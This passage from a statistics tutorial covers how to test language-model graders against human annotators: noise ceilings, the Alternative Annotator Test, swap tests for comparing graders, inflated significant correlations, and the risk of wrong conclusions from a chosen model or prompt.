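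In the brain imaging study, where every shuffle meant fitting a model again, this method found 62.7% of the tests significant with an average of 411 shuffles, compared with 62.8% for the full 1,000 shuffles. A version of the betting method found 62.2% with 245 shuffles. On the activity of 54,591 genes in 1,050 tissue samples, the standard permutation test took more than three and a half days and found 56.4% of the genes significant, while the anytime-valid test took three and a half minutes and found 56.9%.

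The method keeps the guarantee of any correction that works under arbitrary dependence and never loses a rejection when a p-value falls. Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli all meet these conditions. For the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with positively dependent tests, Fischer and colleagues prove the guarantee for the formula above, but support the betting version only with a heuristic argument and simulations. As with a single test, stopping early is worthwhile only when each shuffle is slow, for example when the pipeline retrains a judge every time.

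## Comparing the model with human agreement and with another model

A significant permutation test shows that a grader's scores are related to the human labels, but the relationship can be very weak. Someone choosing a grader usually needs to know whether it is as good as a human rater, or better than another grader. Shuffling the labels doesn't answer either question, because it only shows how a grader with no skill would score.

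For the six chatbot answers from the opening example, the table shows how each person's grades correlate with the average of the other two people's grades, and how the model's scores correlate with that same average.

| Person left out | Person's correlation with the other two | Model's correlation with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Third | 0.96 | 0.79 |

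The model's correlation looks respectable until it stands next to a person's.

### The noise ceiling

Human labels are noisy, so even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1 with them. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach.

Suppose each rating is the sum of the item's true quality and some noise. True quality here means the average grade that a very large group of such raters would give. It has variance $\sigma_T^2$ across items, and the noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$ and is independent from rater to rater. Two raters then have only the true quality in common, so the correlation between them is

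$$r_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Averaging $k$ raters leaves the true quality alone and divides the noise variance by $k$. The reliability of the average, which is its correlation with the average of another $k$ raters, is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. A perfect model's score for each item is exactly the true quality. The covariance of its scores with the average rating is $\sigma_T^2$, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of $\sqrt{R_k}$, which is the noise ceiling. An additional human rater's scores have the same covariance with the average but a larger standard deviation, so their correlation with it is only $\sqrt{r_1 R_k}$.

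| Correlation between two people | People in the average | One more person's correlation with the average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.16 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.16 | 16 | 0.34 | 0.87 |

The values in both columns rise with the number of people in the average, even though the individual people are no better at judging. A correlation with one person is therefore not comparable to a correlation with an average of 16.

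In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria. To check the grades, 16 practising managers rated ten of the decisions on the same criteria, giving 40 ratings each. The average Spearman correlation over the 120 pairs of managers was 0.158, and the model's correlation with the managers' average was 0.715. The researchers concluded that the model follows expert opinion more consistently than any one expert follows another.

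This can't be literally true, because the correlations between pairs of managers ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. The bigger problem is that 0.715 benefits from averaging 16 people and 0.158 doesn't. By the formulas above, a typical manager would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.158 \times 0.738} = 0.34$ with the average of the other 15. The model's correlation is therefore about twice a manager's, not four and a half times. The ceiling is $\sqrt{0.750} = 0.87$, so the model also falls short of what a perfect grader could achieve. (The formulas are exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for Spearman's.)

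The model still beats the typical manager by a clear margin. But using 0.34 for all 16 managers treats them as equally good, and they probably weren't, since correlations between pairs of them were as different as −0.24 and 0.88. The researchers had every rating, so they could have computed each manager's correlation with the other 15 and checked whether any of them matched the model.

The 40 ratings also come from only ten decisions, and a decision that does well on one criterion tends to do well on others. The reported p-value, below 0.001, was calculated as if they were 40 separate items. A permutation test should instead move all four ratings of a decision together. Even if the 40 ratings contained no more information than ten, a correlation of 0.715 would have a p-value of about 0.02, so the relationship is probably real, but its strength is much less certain. The correlations for the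 single criteria were 0.92, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.53, and the first two exceed the overall ceiling of 0.87. This can happen by chance in a sample of ten, where the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.6 to 0.98.

A noise ceiling also depends on who the raters are. The formula counts everything the raters have in common as true quality, including shared mistakes. If all 16 managers overrate confident writing, a model that is perfect by this standard will overrate it too.

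### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with a left-out person into a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It has six steps:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, measure how well the model matches the remaining annotators, and how well the left-out person does. For categories, this is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. For grades, it is the root mean squared difference, where smaller is better.
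3. Compute the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a *tolerance* $\varepsilon$, which allows for the lower cost of the model.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the p-values with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, since the tests share annotators and so depend on each other.
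6. Compute the *winning rate*, the share of annotators for whom the result is significant. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

The test in step 4 is a paired t-test. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the person does better on item $i$, −1 if the model does better and 0 if they tie. With $\bar d$ for the average of these values over $n$ items and $s$ for their standard deviation,

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

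and the model beats the annotator if $t$ is far enough below zero.

When the first person in the six-answer example is left out, the model and that person are equally close to the other two people on answers A, B and D, and the person is closer on C, E and F. The model's share is therefore 3/6, the person's is 6/6, and $\bar d$ is 0.5. Leaving out the second and third person in turn gives $\bar d$ values of 0.5 and 0.67. The model would need a tolerance above 0.5 to beat any of the three people, so it fails the test.

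Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. They tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting. In most datasets, the best model started to pass with fewer than 100 items at a tolerance of 0.2 and with 100 to 150 items at a tolerance of 0.1.

A model that is only as good as the annotators needs more items. Suppose it ties with each of three annotators on 60% of items, does better on 20% and does worse on 20%. With a tolerance of 0.2, it needs about 86 items for an 80% chance of beating any one of them after the correction. With a tolerance of 0.1, it needs about 340. The recommended 50 to 100 items are therefore enough mainly for models that are better than the annotators.

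The correction also limits false passes. With three annotators, the model needs two wins to pass. If it truly beats only one of them, at least half of the wins in any pass are false. The correction keeps the expected share of false wins at or below 5%, so a false pass happens at most 10% of the time.

### Objections to the test

The tolerance affects the result more than any other choice the researcher makes. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the tolerance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing experts saves more money. The test is therefore most lenient where people are likely to care most about errors. With a tolerance of 0.2 and enough items, a model can pass even if it does worse than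 an expert on 30% of items and better on only 15%. Calderon and colleagues accept any value the researcher can justify, and they list the consequences of annotation mistakes as one consideration. For medical or safety labels, the tolerance should usually be well below 0.2.

Skewed labels cause a different problem: a model can pass by giving mostly the top grade. In SummEval, a collection of graded summaries with many ties, the experts gave the top grade of 5 for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small open model, also gave mostly 5s and passed on this criterion. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and did much worse. Yet Mistral's Pearson correlation with people over all four criteria was 0.12, the lowest of the six models.

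A program that gives every summary a 5 would also pass. It ties with an expert whenever the expert gives a 5, so the expert can beat it on at most 11% of summaries, well within the tolerance of 0.2. With 100 summaries, the t-test would usually be significant. But a constant score has no correlation with anything, so it would never pass a permutation test. It is therefore worth running both tests. Calderon and colleagues also propose a version of their test that gives more weight to items with rare labels.

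Passing this test is also easy to overrate. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under the test gives the panel's majority label or average grade. The test therefore rewards closeness to the average, and a single person is easy to beat because their ratings are noisy. With raters as noisy as the 16 managers, a model with a correlation of about 0.34 with the average would match a typical rater, although the ceiling is 0.87. A model that passes is a reasonable substitute for one more person of the same kind, but it isn't necessarily as good as the whole panel. Weak annotators make passing even easier, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the annotators are and how well they agree with each other.

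Researchers already use the test. For example, *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) ran it with graduate students as annotators to justify using GPT-5-mini to label patterns in the internal activity of language models.

### Many annotators with few items each

The t-tests need enough items from each annotator, and crowdsourced annotators often rate too few. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, so no test against a single person had a realistic chance of being significant. The researchers instead reported the *average advantage probability*, which is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out person, averaged over all annotators.

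The advantage probability is easy to misread because ties count in the model's favour. Suppose people choose between two options and a left-out person sides with the majority of the others on 80% of items. A model that guesses at random ties with the person on half the items. On the other half, it matches the majority only when the person doesn't, which happens 20% of the time. Guessing therefore gives an advantage probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. GPT-4o reached 0.77 on the MT-Bench dataset and still didn't beat any of the three experts. Analysts can find the right baseline by repeatedly shuffling the model's choices across items and computing the advantage probability each time.

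In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) designed a test that can be used without knowing who gave which label. They write that the older test requires the same annotators to label every item, which 11 of their 20 datasets don't satisfy. This slightly overstates the requirement, since the older test's formulas let annotators label different items, as they did in some of its original datasets. But the older test does require annotator identities and enough labels from each annotator, and many datasets have neither.

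Their version works with panels of three:

1. Draw items at random with replacement, as in the bootstrap.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three labels, picked at random, with the model's label.
4. Measure the agreement within both panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.
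5. Add a margin of 10% of the human disagreement to the change in alpha.
6. Repeat 300 times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04. The mixed panel's alpha can then be as low as 0.56. Two of the mixed panel's three pairs involve the model, so the model's agreement with a person can be about 0.06 lower than agreement between two people.

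In simulations with known correct labels and 200 items, this test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. Omar and colleagues also compared it with the Alternative Annotator Test and a version of the Statistical Turing Test that replaces all of one annotator's labels with the model's. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, the new test accepted more of the good models. Real data with known answers are rare, but one set of photographs has them. On those photographs, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

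Across all the datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt. The number rose to 95 when a model could pass with any of up to five prompting methods. Some of the 24 extra passes are probably luck, because trying more prompts gives a model more chances to pass.

The margin grows with human disagreement, so a model that labels at random can pass when the human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Like every test against human labels, the test can't detect errors that the model and the people share. It can also hide disagreement between groups. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed with all annotators pooled, but three of them failed when the panels contained only Latinx annotators. These failures could reflect a real difference in views or the smaller number of labels.

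### Models, students and crowd workers on the same texts

The most direct comparison so far is Nakamura, Tan and Yean's *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). It uses one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. The three authors (all PhD students) and 13 models labelled 100 texts per study using the same written instructions. In addition, 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts per study.

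They compared each model with one student at a time, so the comparison is like for like. The last column below, which is not in their paper, applies the single-rater noise ceiling, $\sqrt{r_1}$, with alpha in place of the correlation. This substitution is a fair approximation for yes-or-no labels.

| Studies | Alpha between students | Alpha between a model and a student | Approximate ceiling for a perfect model |
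|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher student agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Seven with lower student agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.53 |

The range covers 12 of the models. The exception, Mistral 7B, was the oldest and agreed less with the students. In both groups of studies, crowd workers also agreed less with the students than the recent models did.

The models had trouble with the same texts as the people. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched a student's label on about 89% of the texts where the other two students agreed and about 66% where they differed. For one study, the researchers rewrote the instructions to define the category more clearly, and the students and models labelled the texts again. Agreement between the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the students reached 0.54 to 0.64. Part of the students' gain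 may come from having written the new instructions and seen the texts before, but this can't explain the models' gain. Unclear instructions had evidently caused much of the disagreement.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between a model and a person shouldn't automatically count as the model's error, and the evidence supports this for the recent models. But "equivalence" in the title is too strong, because the study compares averages across 14 tasks without setting how large a difference would still count as equivalent. The Alternative Annotator Test sets this with its tolerance. The students also had no training or practice round, and the researchers acknowledge that trained coders would probably agree more, so a model that matches these students is probably still below the level of agreement people can reach.

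### Comparing two graders

Suppose two graders score the same 50 answers. One has a correlation of 0.30 with the human labels (p = 0.034) and the other has 0.25 (p = 0.08). Only one result is significant, but this doesn't show that the first grader is better. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, so do the chance parts of their correlations with the labels. The difference between the two then has a standard deviation of roughly

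$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.5)}{49}} = 0.14,$$

and the observed difference is only 0.05.

Shuffling the human labels is the wrong way to test this difference, because it destroys both correlations. The null hypothesis is that the graders are equally good, and both may be very good. Deutsch and colleagues proposed a *swap test* in 2021, when developers graded summaries with formulas such as ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. The human labels stay in place, and the computer swaps the two graders' scores:

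1. Rescale both graders' scores to the same mean and standard deviation.
2. Compute the difference between their correlations with the human labels.
3. For each item, flip a coin and swap the two graders' scores if it lands heads.
4. Compute the difference again, and repeat many times.

In the maximum-statistic example, two prompts ranked five answers 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, and their correlations with the human ranking were 0.9 and 0.8. The prompts differ only on the third and fourth answers, so swapping their ranks on each answer gives only four outcomes, with differences in correlation of 0.10, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.10. The observed difference, 0.10, is the largest, so the one-sided p-value is 1/4. Answers that both prompts rank the same add nothing to the test, so comparing two similar prompts requires a large sample.

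Summaries are clustered both by article and by the summarization system that wrote them, so there are three ways to swap:

| Variant | What a coin flip swaps | Intended conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All of a system's scores | Holds for new systems on the same articles |
| Articles | All scores for an article | Holds for new articles with the same systems |
| Both | One summary's scores | Holds for new systems and new articles |

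Deutsch and colleagues recommend the last variant, swapping single summaries, because it had the most power in their simulation. They made a worse grader by running ROUGE on only a random part of each summary, and counted how often each test detected that the full version was better. A bootstrap test and Williams' test, the standard method in machine translation, almost never did when the correlation was between the systems' average scores. Williams' test is much weaker when correlations are moderate. On data from a translation contest, it found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of graders with an average correlation of 0.9, but only 3 after the researchers shifted the average to 0.6.

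However, the simulation measured only power, not false positives, and swapping single summaries can produce too many false positives when the correlation is between system averages. Suppose two graders are equally good overall, but each consistently overrates different systems. These quirks don't average out over 100 articles. After the coin flips, each grader's average for a system mixes both graders' scores, and the gap between the two averages shrinks to about a tenth of its real size. The swapped differences are then much too small. In this extreme case, a one-sided test at the 5% level would give a false positive in more than 40% of samples. Real graders' quirks are less consistent, so the error would be smaller but in the same direction. Swapping whole systems, like shuffling whole websites, avoids the error but loses some power.

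The published algorithm also returns $c/k$, the number of larger differences divided by the number of repetitions, without adding one to either number, so it can report a p-value of zero.

Deutsch and colleagues expected their 95% bootstrap intervals, computed from half of the data, to contain the correlation in the other half 95% of the time. This target is too high, because the correlation in the other half has its own sampling error. The difference between the two correlations has $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of either one, so a correct 95% interval contains the other half's correlation about 83% of the time.

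| Method, for correlations between system averages | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling articles only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Textbook formula for bell-shaped data | 72% | 87% | 85% |

By the 83% standard, resampling only articles still gives intervals that are far too narrow. Resampling both articles and systems gives the right width for 58 systems but intervals that are too wide for 16 and 25, where resampling only systems or using the textbook formula comes closer.

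The reported intervals for ROUGE are probably somewhat too wide on the smaller datasets, but the uncertainty is large in any case. For one version of ROUGE, the 95% interval for Kendall's tau ran from 0.49 to 0.74 with 58 systems and from −0.09 to 0.84 with 16. The second interval is consistent with ROUGE ordering nearly all pairs of systems as people do or doing no better than chance.

Later work on model graders has mostly moved from comparing correlations to testing whether a model can replace a person. Rotem Dror co-wrote the swap test and both replacement tests, neither of which involves a swap. To choose between two models, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average advantage probability, and Omar and colleagues recommend the average agreement of the panels that include the model. Both measures rank the models but don't test the difference between them. An analyst who wants to claim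 that one grader is better than another still needs such a test. For a single column of unrelated items, the swap test is a simple choice, with one added to the numerator and denominator of its p-value.

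## Limits of significance testing in annotation studies

A permutation test can support a bad decision even when it uses the right shuffle, enough shuffles and the right correction. The p-value depends on the number of items as much as on the grader, and it applies only to the people, model and prompt that produced the labels and scores.

### Significant but negligible correlations

Suppose a grader scores 10,000 answers and its scores have a correlation of 0.02 with the human labels. Shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of 0.01 in a sample of this size, so the two-sided p-value is 0.045. But the squared correlation is 0.0004, which means a straight-line prediction from the scores accounts for 0.04% of the variation in the labels.

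A correlation of 0.02 is almost no use, even when the grader has many answers to choose from. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the correlation also holds among answers to the same question, the chosen answer's human grade is on average about 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be 0.75 standard deviations above.

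A better approach is to choose beforehand the smallest correlation that would make the grader useful, say 0.3, and then check whether the whole 95% confidence interval lies above it. The interval has to come from the bootstrap or a textbook formula, not from shuffling. If a grader's true correlation is 0.4, about 47 items give an 80% chance of a significant difference from zero, but the same chance that the whole interval lies above 0.3 requires about 600.

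### Small samples and exaggerated correlations

With few items, significant correlations look stronger than they are. If a study has 30 items and the true correlation is 0.3, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed correlation of at least 0.306. The test therefore succeeds only about half the time, and every significant estimate is higher than the true correlation, with an average of 0.43.

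| Items | Lowest significant r | Chance of significance if the true r is 0.3 | Average significant r | Chance of significance if the true r is 0.1 | Average significant r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.306 | 50% | 0.43 | 13% | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.235 | 69% | 0.37 | 17% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% | 0.22 |

On 30 items, the two graders' significant correlations have nearly the same average, although one grader is three times as good as the other. A reader who sees only a significant correlation of about 0.4 can hardly tell which grader produced it.

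When people publish or act on only the statistically significant correlations, those correlations tend to exaggerate the true value. Statisticians call this a *Type M error*, with M for magnitude. The average correlation over all samples, significant or not, is very close to the true value, so reporting every result removes the exaggeration. Measuring the correlation again on fresh items after the test also removes it.

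### A small p-value and a mediocre judge

*T1-Bench* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of a paper that goes from a small p-value to a claim about usefulness. It tests customer-service agents, programs that use a language model to search, book and cancel things for a customer. A judge model, Gemma 4 26B, graded conversations from 1 to 5 for coherence and helpfulness. Six people with graduate degrees then graded 60 of the conversations on the same scale.

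| Criterion | Judge's ρ with people | p-value | 95% interval | One more person's expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.457 | 0.0002 | 0.23 to 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.525 | 0.00002 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.77 |

The last two columns are not in the paper. The intervals come from the standard formula for normally distributed data. The last column comes from the noise-ceiling formulas, taking the annotators' Krippendorff's alpha (0.69 and 0.66) as the correlation between two annotators.

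Winata and colleagues conclude that the results support the judge as a "scalable proxy" for human evaluation, but the p-values show only that the judge does better than chance. A correlation of 0.457 means the judge puts two random conversations in the same order as the annotators about 66% of the time, with an interval of 58% to 73%. A seventh annotator would probably do much better. The paper's methods section describes a slightly different calculation, which correlates the judge with each annotator and then averages the results. If the figures were calculated that way, they should be compared with the agreement between two annotators, 0.69 and 0.66. The judge still falls short, though the helpfulness interval would then barely include the human figure.

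The best argument for the judge is that the benchmark averages its scores over hundreds of conversations, which reduces random errors but not errors the judge repeats. Some averages are also too close to the top of the scale to distinguish the models well. Six of the 12 models have an average coherence score between 4.97 and 4.99. Further down the scale, GPT-5.4 nano averages 4.38 for helpfulness and GPT-OSS 20B averages 3.39, although GPT-OSS 20B is more likely to complete a task at least once in three attempts (37% against 20%). Completing a task requires the right tools, settings and outputs, so a helpful conversation can still fail. The 60 graded conversations don't show which of the two rankings people would agree with.

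The sample also mixes conversations from different models and from four levels of difficulty. If people and the judge both gave low scores to the few conversations from one weak model, those alone could produce much of the correlation. Shuffling scores only within each model's conversations would test whether the judge agrees with people beyond such differences between models.

### Disagreement behind a single label

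Suppose every annotator gives one answer a 3, while another answer gets equal numbers of 1s and 5s. Both average 3, so a permutation test on the average labels treats them the same. A model that gives both a 3 matches the labels exactly, although no annotator gave the second answer a 3.

Elangovan and colleagues measured how much such averaging can make a model look better than it is. They used 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, for each of which five people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They had Claude Sonnet 3 label each pair 20 times and compared its majority label with the human one.

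| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | Alpha among people | Alpha between the two majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

In the first row, the model seems to agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other. The other rows show that this lead comes from the pairs that people find ambiguous and disappears on the clear ones. All four rows would be highly significant in a permutation test, so the p-values would not reveal this difference.

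With enough ambiguous items, a random labeller appears to be as good as a person. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues gave each item two human labels and one random label. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the random label must match one of them, so it can't do worse than they did.

The 1.00 in the second row makes the model look slightly worse than it should, because it comes from selecting items on which all five people agreed, and a sixth person would sometimes disagree with them. The model's disagreement with the unanimous label is a more reliable measure. It was 11% on these pairs and 20% on those in SNLI, a similar dataset. Asking the model again wouldn't help, because its 20 answers to a question were nearly always the same. Consistent errors on labels that people are this sure of are a more serious problem than disagreements on ambiguous items, especially for medical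 or safety labels.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the model and the human graders use the scale in the same way. On coherence in SummEval, a collection of graded summaries, Mistral Large 2's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the median human grade. But the model gave no summary a 1 and almost none a 5, although the median human grade was 5 for over 24% of them.

For tasks on which people reasonably differ, Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that keeps all the ratings, called binned Jensen–Shannon divergence. It groups the items by their median human grade, then compares the distributions of human and model grades within each group. The measure is 0 if the two distributions match in every group and 1 if they never overlap. It can miss errors on individual items, because two mistakes in opposite directions within a group may leave the distribution unchanged. Elangovan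 and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the correlation separately for items with high and low human agreement.

### New annotators

Shuffling labels across items shows how much the correlation would vary if the same labels were paired with different items. The annotators stay the same, so a small p-value doesn't show that the model would agree with other annotators. Similarly, shuffling labels within three text passages doesn't show whether the correlation would hold on a fourth.

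A study with few annotators can leave large uncertainty about a model's average correlation with people in general. Suppose the model's correlation with individual people averages 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between people. A study with three annotators and 10,000 items would measure its correlation with each annotator to within about 0.02. But the average over the three has a standard error of 0.20/√3 ≈ 0.12 as an estimate for people in general. With only three people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.80, and adding items doesn't narrow it.

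A study's conclusions can depend on who labels the data. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied sentences from TED talks that express feelings, moral judgments or aesthetic opinions. After a semester of training, 24 linguistics students classified the sentences, with two students assigned to each talk. A senior linguist classified 440 of them. The students didn't agree well with each other, and the models agreed best with the linguist. Someone who had only the students' labels might have rejected the models. The study had only one expert, though, so the result may depend partly on how that person reads the categories.

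What annotators are told about a model also affects their labels. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a description of it that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Before using the model, people who read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read the modest one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close, although the description had no effect on the quality of their work. If such ratings served as human labels, a grader's scores could correlate with them because the grader had picked up a model's reputation.

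Many studies don't need to generalize beyond their annotators. If a hospital wants a model that matches its own three radiologists, their labels are the target. A claim about people in general needs more annotators, preferably with different backgrounds, and a bootstrap that resamples both annotators and items. Deutsch and colleagues resampled both systems and articles in the same way.

### Changing the model or the prompt

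A model's labels can correlate highly with human labels and still give wrong results in a later analysis. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one of two parties writes more about the economy, when in fact 30% of each party's texts are about it. The model correctly labels all of these texts, but it also wrongly marks 10% of party A's other texts and 2% of party B's. Its labels are correct for 96% of texts and have a correlation of 0.91 with the true labels. Using the model's labels, the researcher would find that 37% of party A's texts are about the economy, compared with 31% of party B's. With 1,000 texts from each party, the p-value for this nonexistent difference is 0.008.

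Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and several prompts, which gave 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. The most common error was missing a real effect. Even when the model's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the estimated size was wrong in 41% to 77% of cases on average.

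*LLM hacking* means drawing a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model or prompt. The name is an analogy with *p-hacking*, the practice of trying different analyses until one is significant. LLM hacking can be accidental or deliberate. By choosing among the tested models and a few reworded prompts, a researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect. The same freedom could have reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects, and readers of the finished paper would not have been able to detect either problem.

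The risk depended mainly on how close the human-label result was to the significance threshold. For p-values near 0.05, error rates approached 70%. The overall figure overstates the problem, because the study counts a human-label p-value of 0.04 as a real effect and one of 0.06 as none. A second panel of people would also have reversed many of these conclusions. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. Agreement between human annotators didn't predict the risk. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk across all the tests, although someone determined to get the wrong result could still find a wording that produced it.

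Using only 100 human labels kept false positives at around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues recommend using human labels alone to support a claim of a new discovery. For everything else, they recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

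Technical choices, such as how to combine a model's repeated grades, can also change the correlation. Elangovan and colleagues looked at summaries that all three experts had graded the same for relevance, so the method of combining the human grades could not affect the result. Claude Sonnet 3 had graded each summary 20 times. The Spearman correlation between the human and model grades was 0.49 using the median of the model's grades and 0.60 using their mean.

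### When zero correlation is a serious possibility

Some statisticians have long objected that tests of "no relationship" are uninformative, since in most fields everything is related to everything else at least slightly. On this view, the null hypothesis is false before anyone collects data, and a nonsignificant result only shows that the sample was too small. The objection is stronger for capable language models. If a model can summarize a legal contract, its scores for essays are very unlikely to have a correlation of exactly zero with people's grades.

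This is a good reason not to treat rejecting the null hypothesis as an achievement, but the test is modestly useful as a check on the data. Suppose the human labels and model scores are in separate files, and a script sorts one of them, so the scores no longer line up with the right answers. A grader with a correlation of 0.6 on 200 answers would then have a correlation near zero. A nonsignificant result for a model known to be capable is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the files.

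A significance test catches only complete mismatches between scores and labels. If a missing row shifts the labels from answer 101 onwards in a set of 200, half of the pairs are still right. The correlation falls to about 0.3, which still has a two-sided p-value of about 0.00002. A one-row shift is even harder to detect if the file lists the answers by source, because most answers then get the label of a neighbour from the same source. Reading 20 random rows is also quick and is a better safeguard.

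The other use is for tasks where a model's skill really could be zero, such as judging research proposals, which even experts do inconsistently.

### Near-chance results on research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers graded 135 model-written proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both grades and put the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' grades matched these labels for 77% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 19 models compared, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%.

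Sixty percent is about 55 pairs out of 92. Tossing a coin for each pair would get at least 55 right 3.8% of the time, so the result is just significant in a one-sided test. But Fable 5 was the best of 19 models, which weakens this evidence. If all 19 had been tossing coins independently, at least one would have reached 55 about half the time.

The pairs also overlap, since they come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as 10 pairs. Suppose a model ranks the 50 proposals in an order that has nothing to do with their quality, and people preferred proposal A to both B and C. The model gets both pairs right if it ranks A first of the three, which has a probability of 1/3. For two unrelated pairs the probability would be 1/4. Lucky and unlucky guesses therefore come in groups, and the score varies more than it would with coin tosses. If each proposal is nearly always on the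 preferred side or nearly always on the other, the variance of the number of correct pairs is at least

$$\frac{92}{4} + \frac{1}{12}\sum_k d_k(d_k-1) \approx 23 + 41 = 64,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of pairs that contain proposal $k$, about 3.7 on average. The standard deviation is then 8 pairs instead of 4.8, and the p-value for 55 correct pairs is about 0.14. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs aren't independent. They also had the models grade proposals one at a time, a version in which Fable 5 scored 58%. An analyst can test those grades properly by shuffling them among the 50 proposals.

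None of this shows that Fable 5 has no skill. Even with 92 independent pairs, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score significantly better than chance only about 56% of the time. Fable 5's score also changed with the amount of reasoning, from 48% when it did little to 60% when it did the most. When the prompt left out the question, models scored 17 percentage points higher on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so this is a gain of about three pairs.

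The gap between the best model and the 77% agreement for people is larger than the noise in either figure would usually produce. But researchers reached this agreement only after discussion and after less certain judgments were removed. Before that, they agreed on 53% of pairs, barely better than chance.

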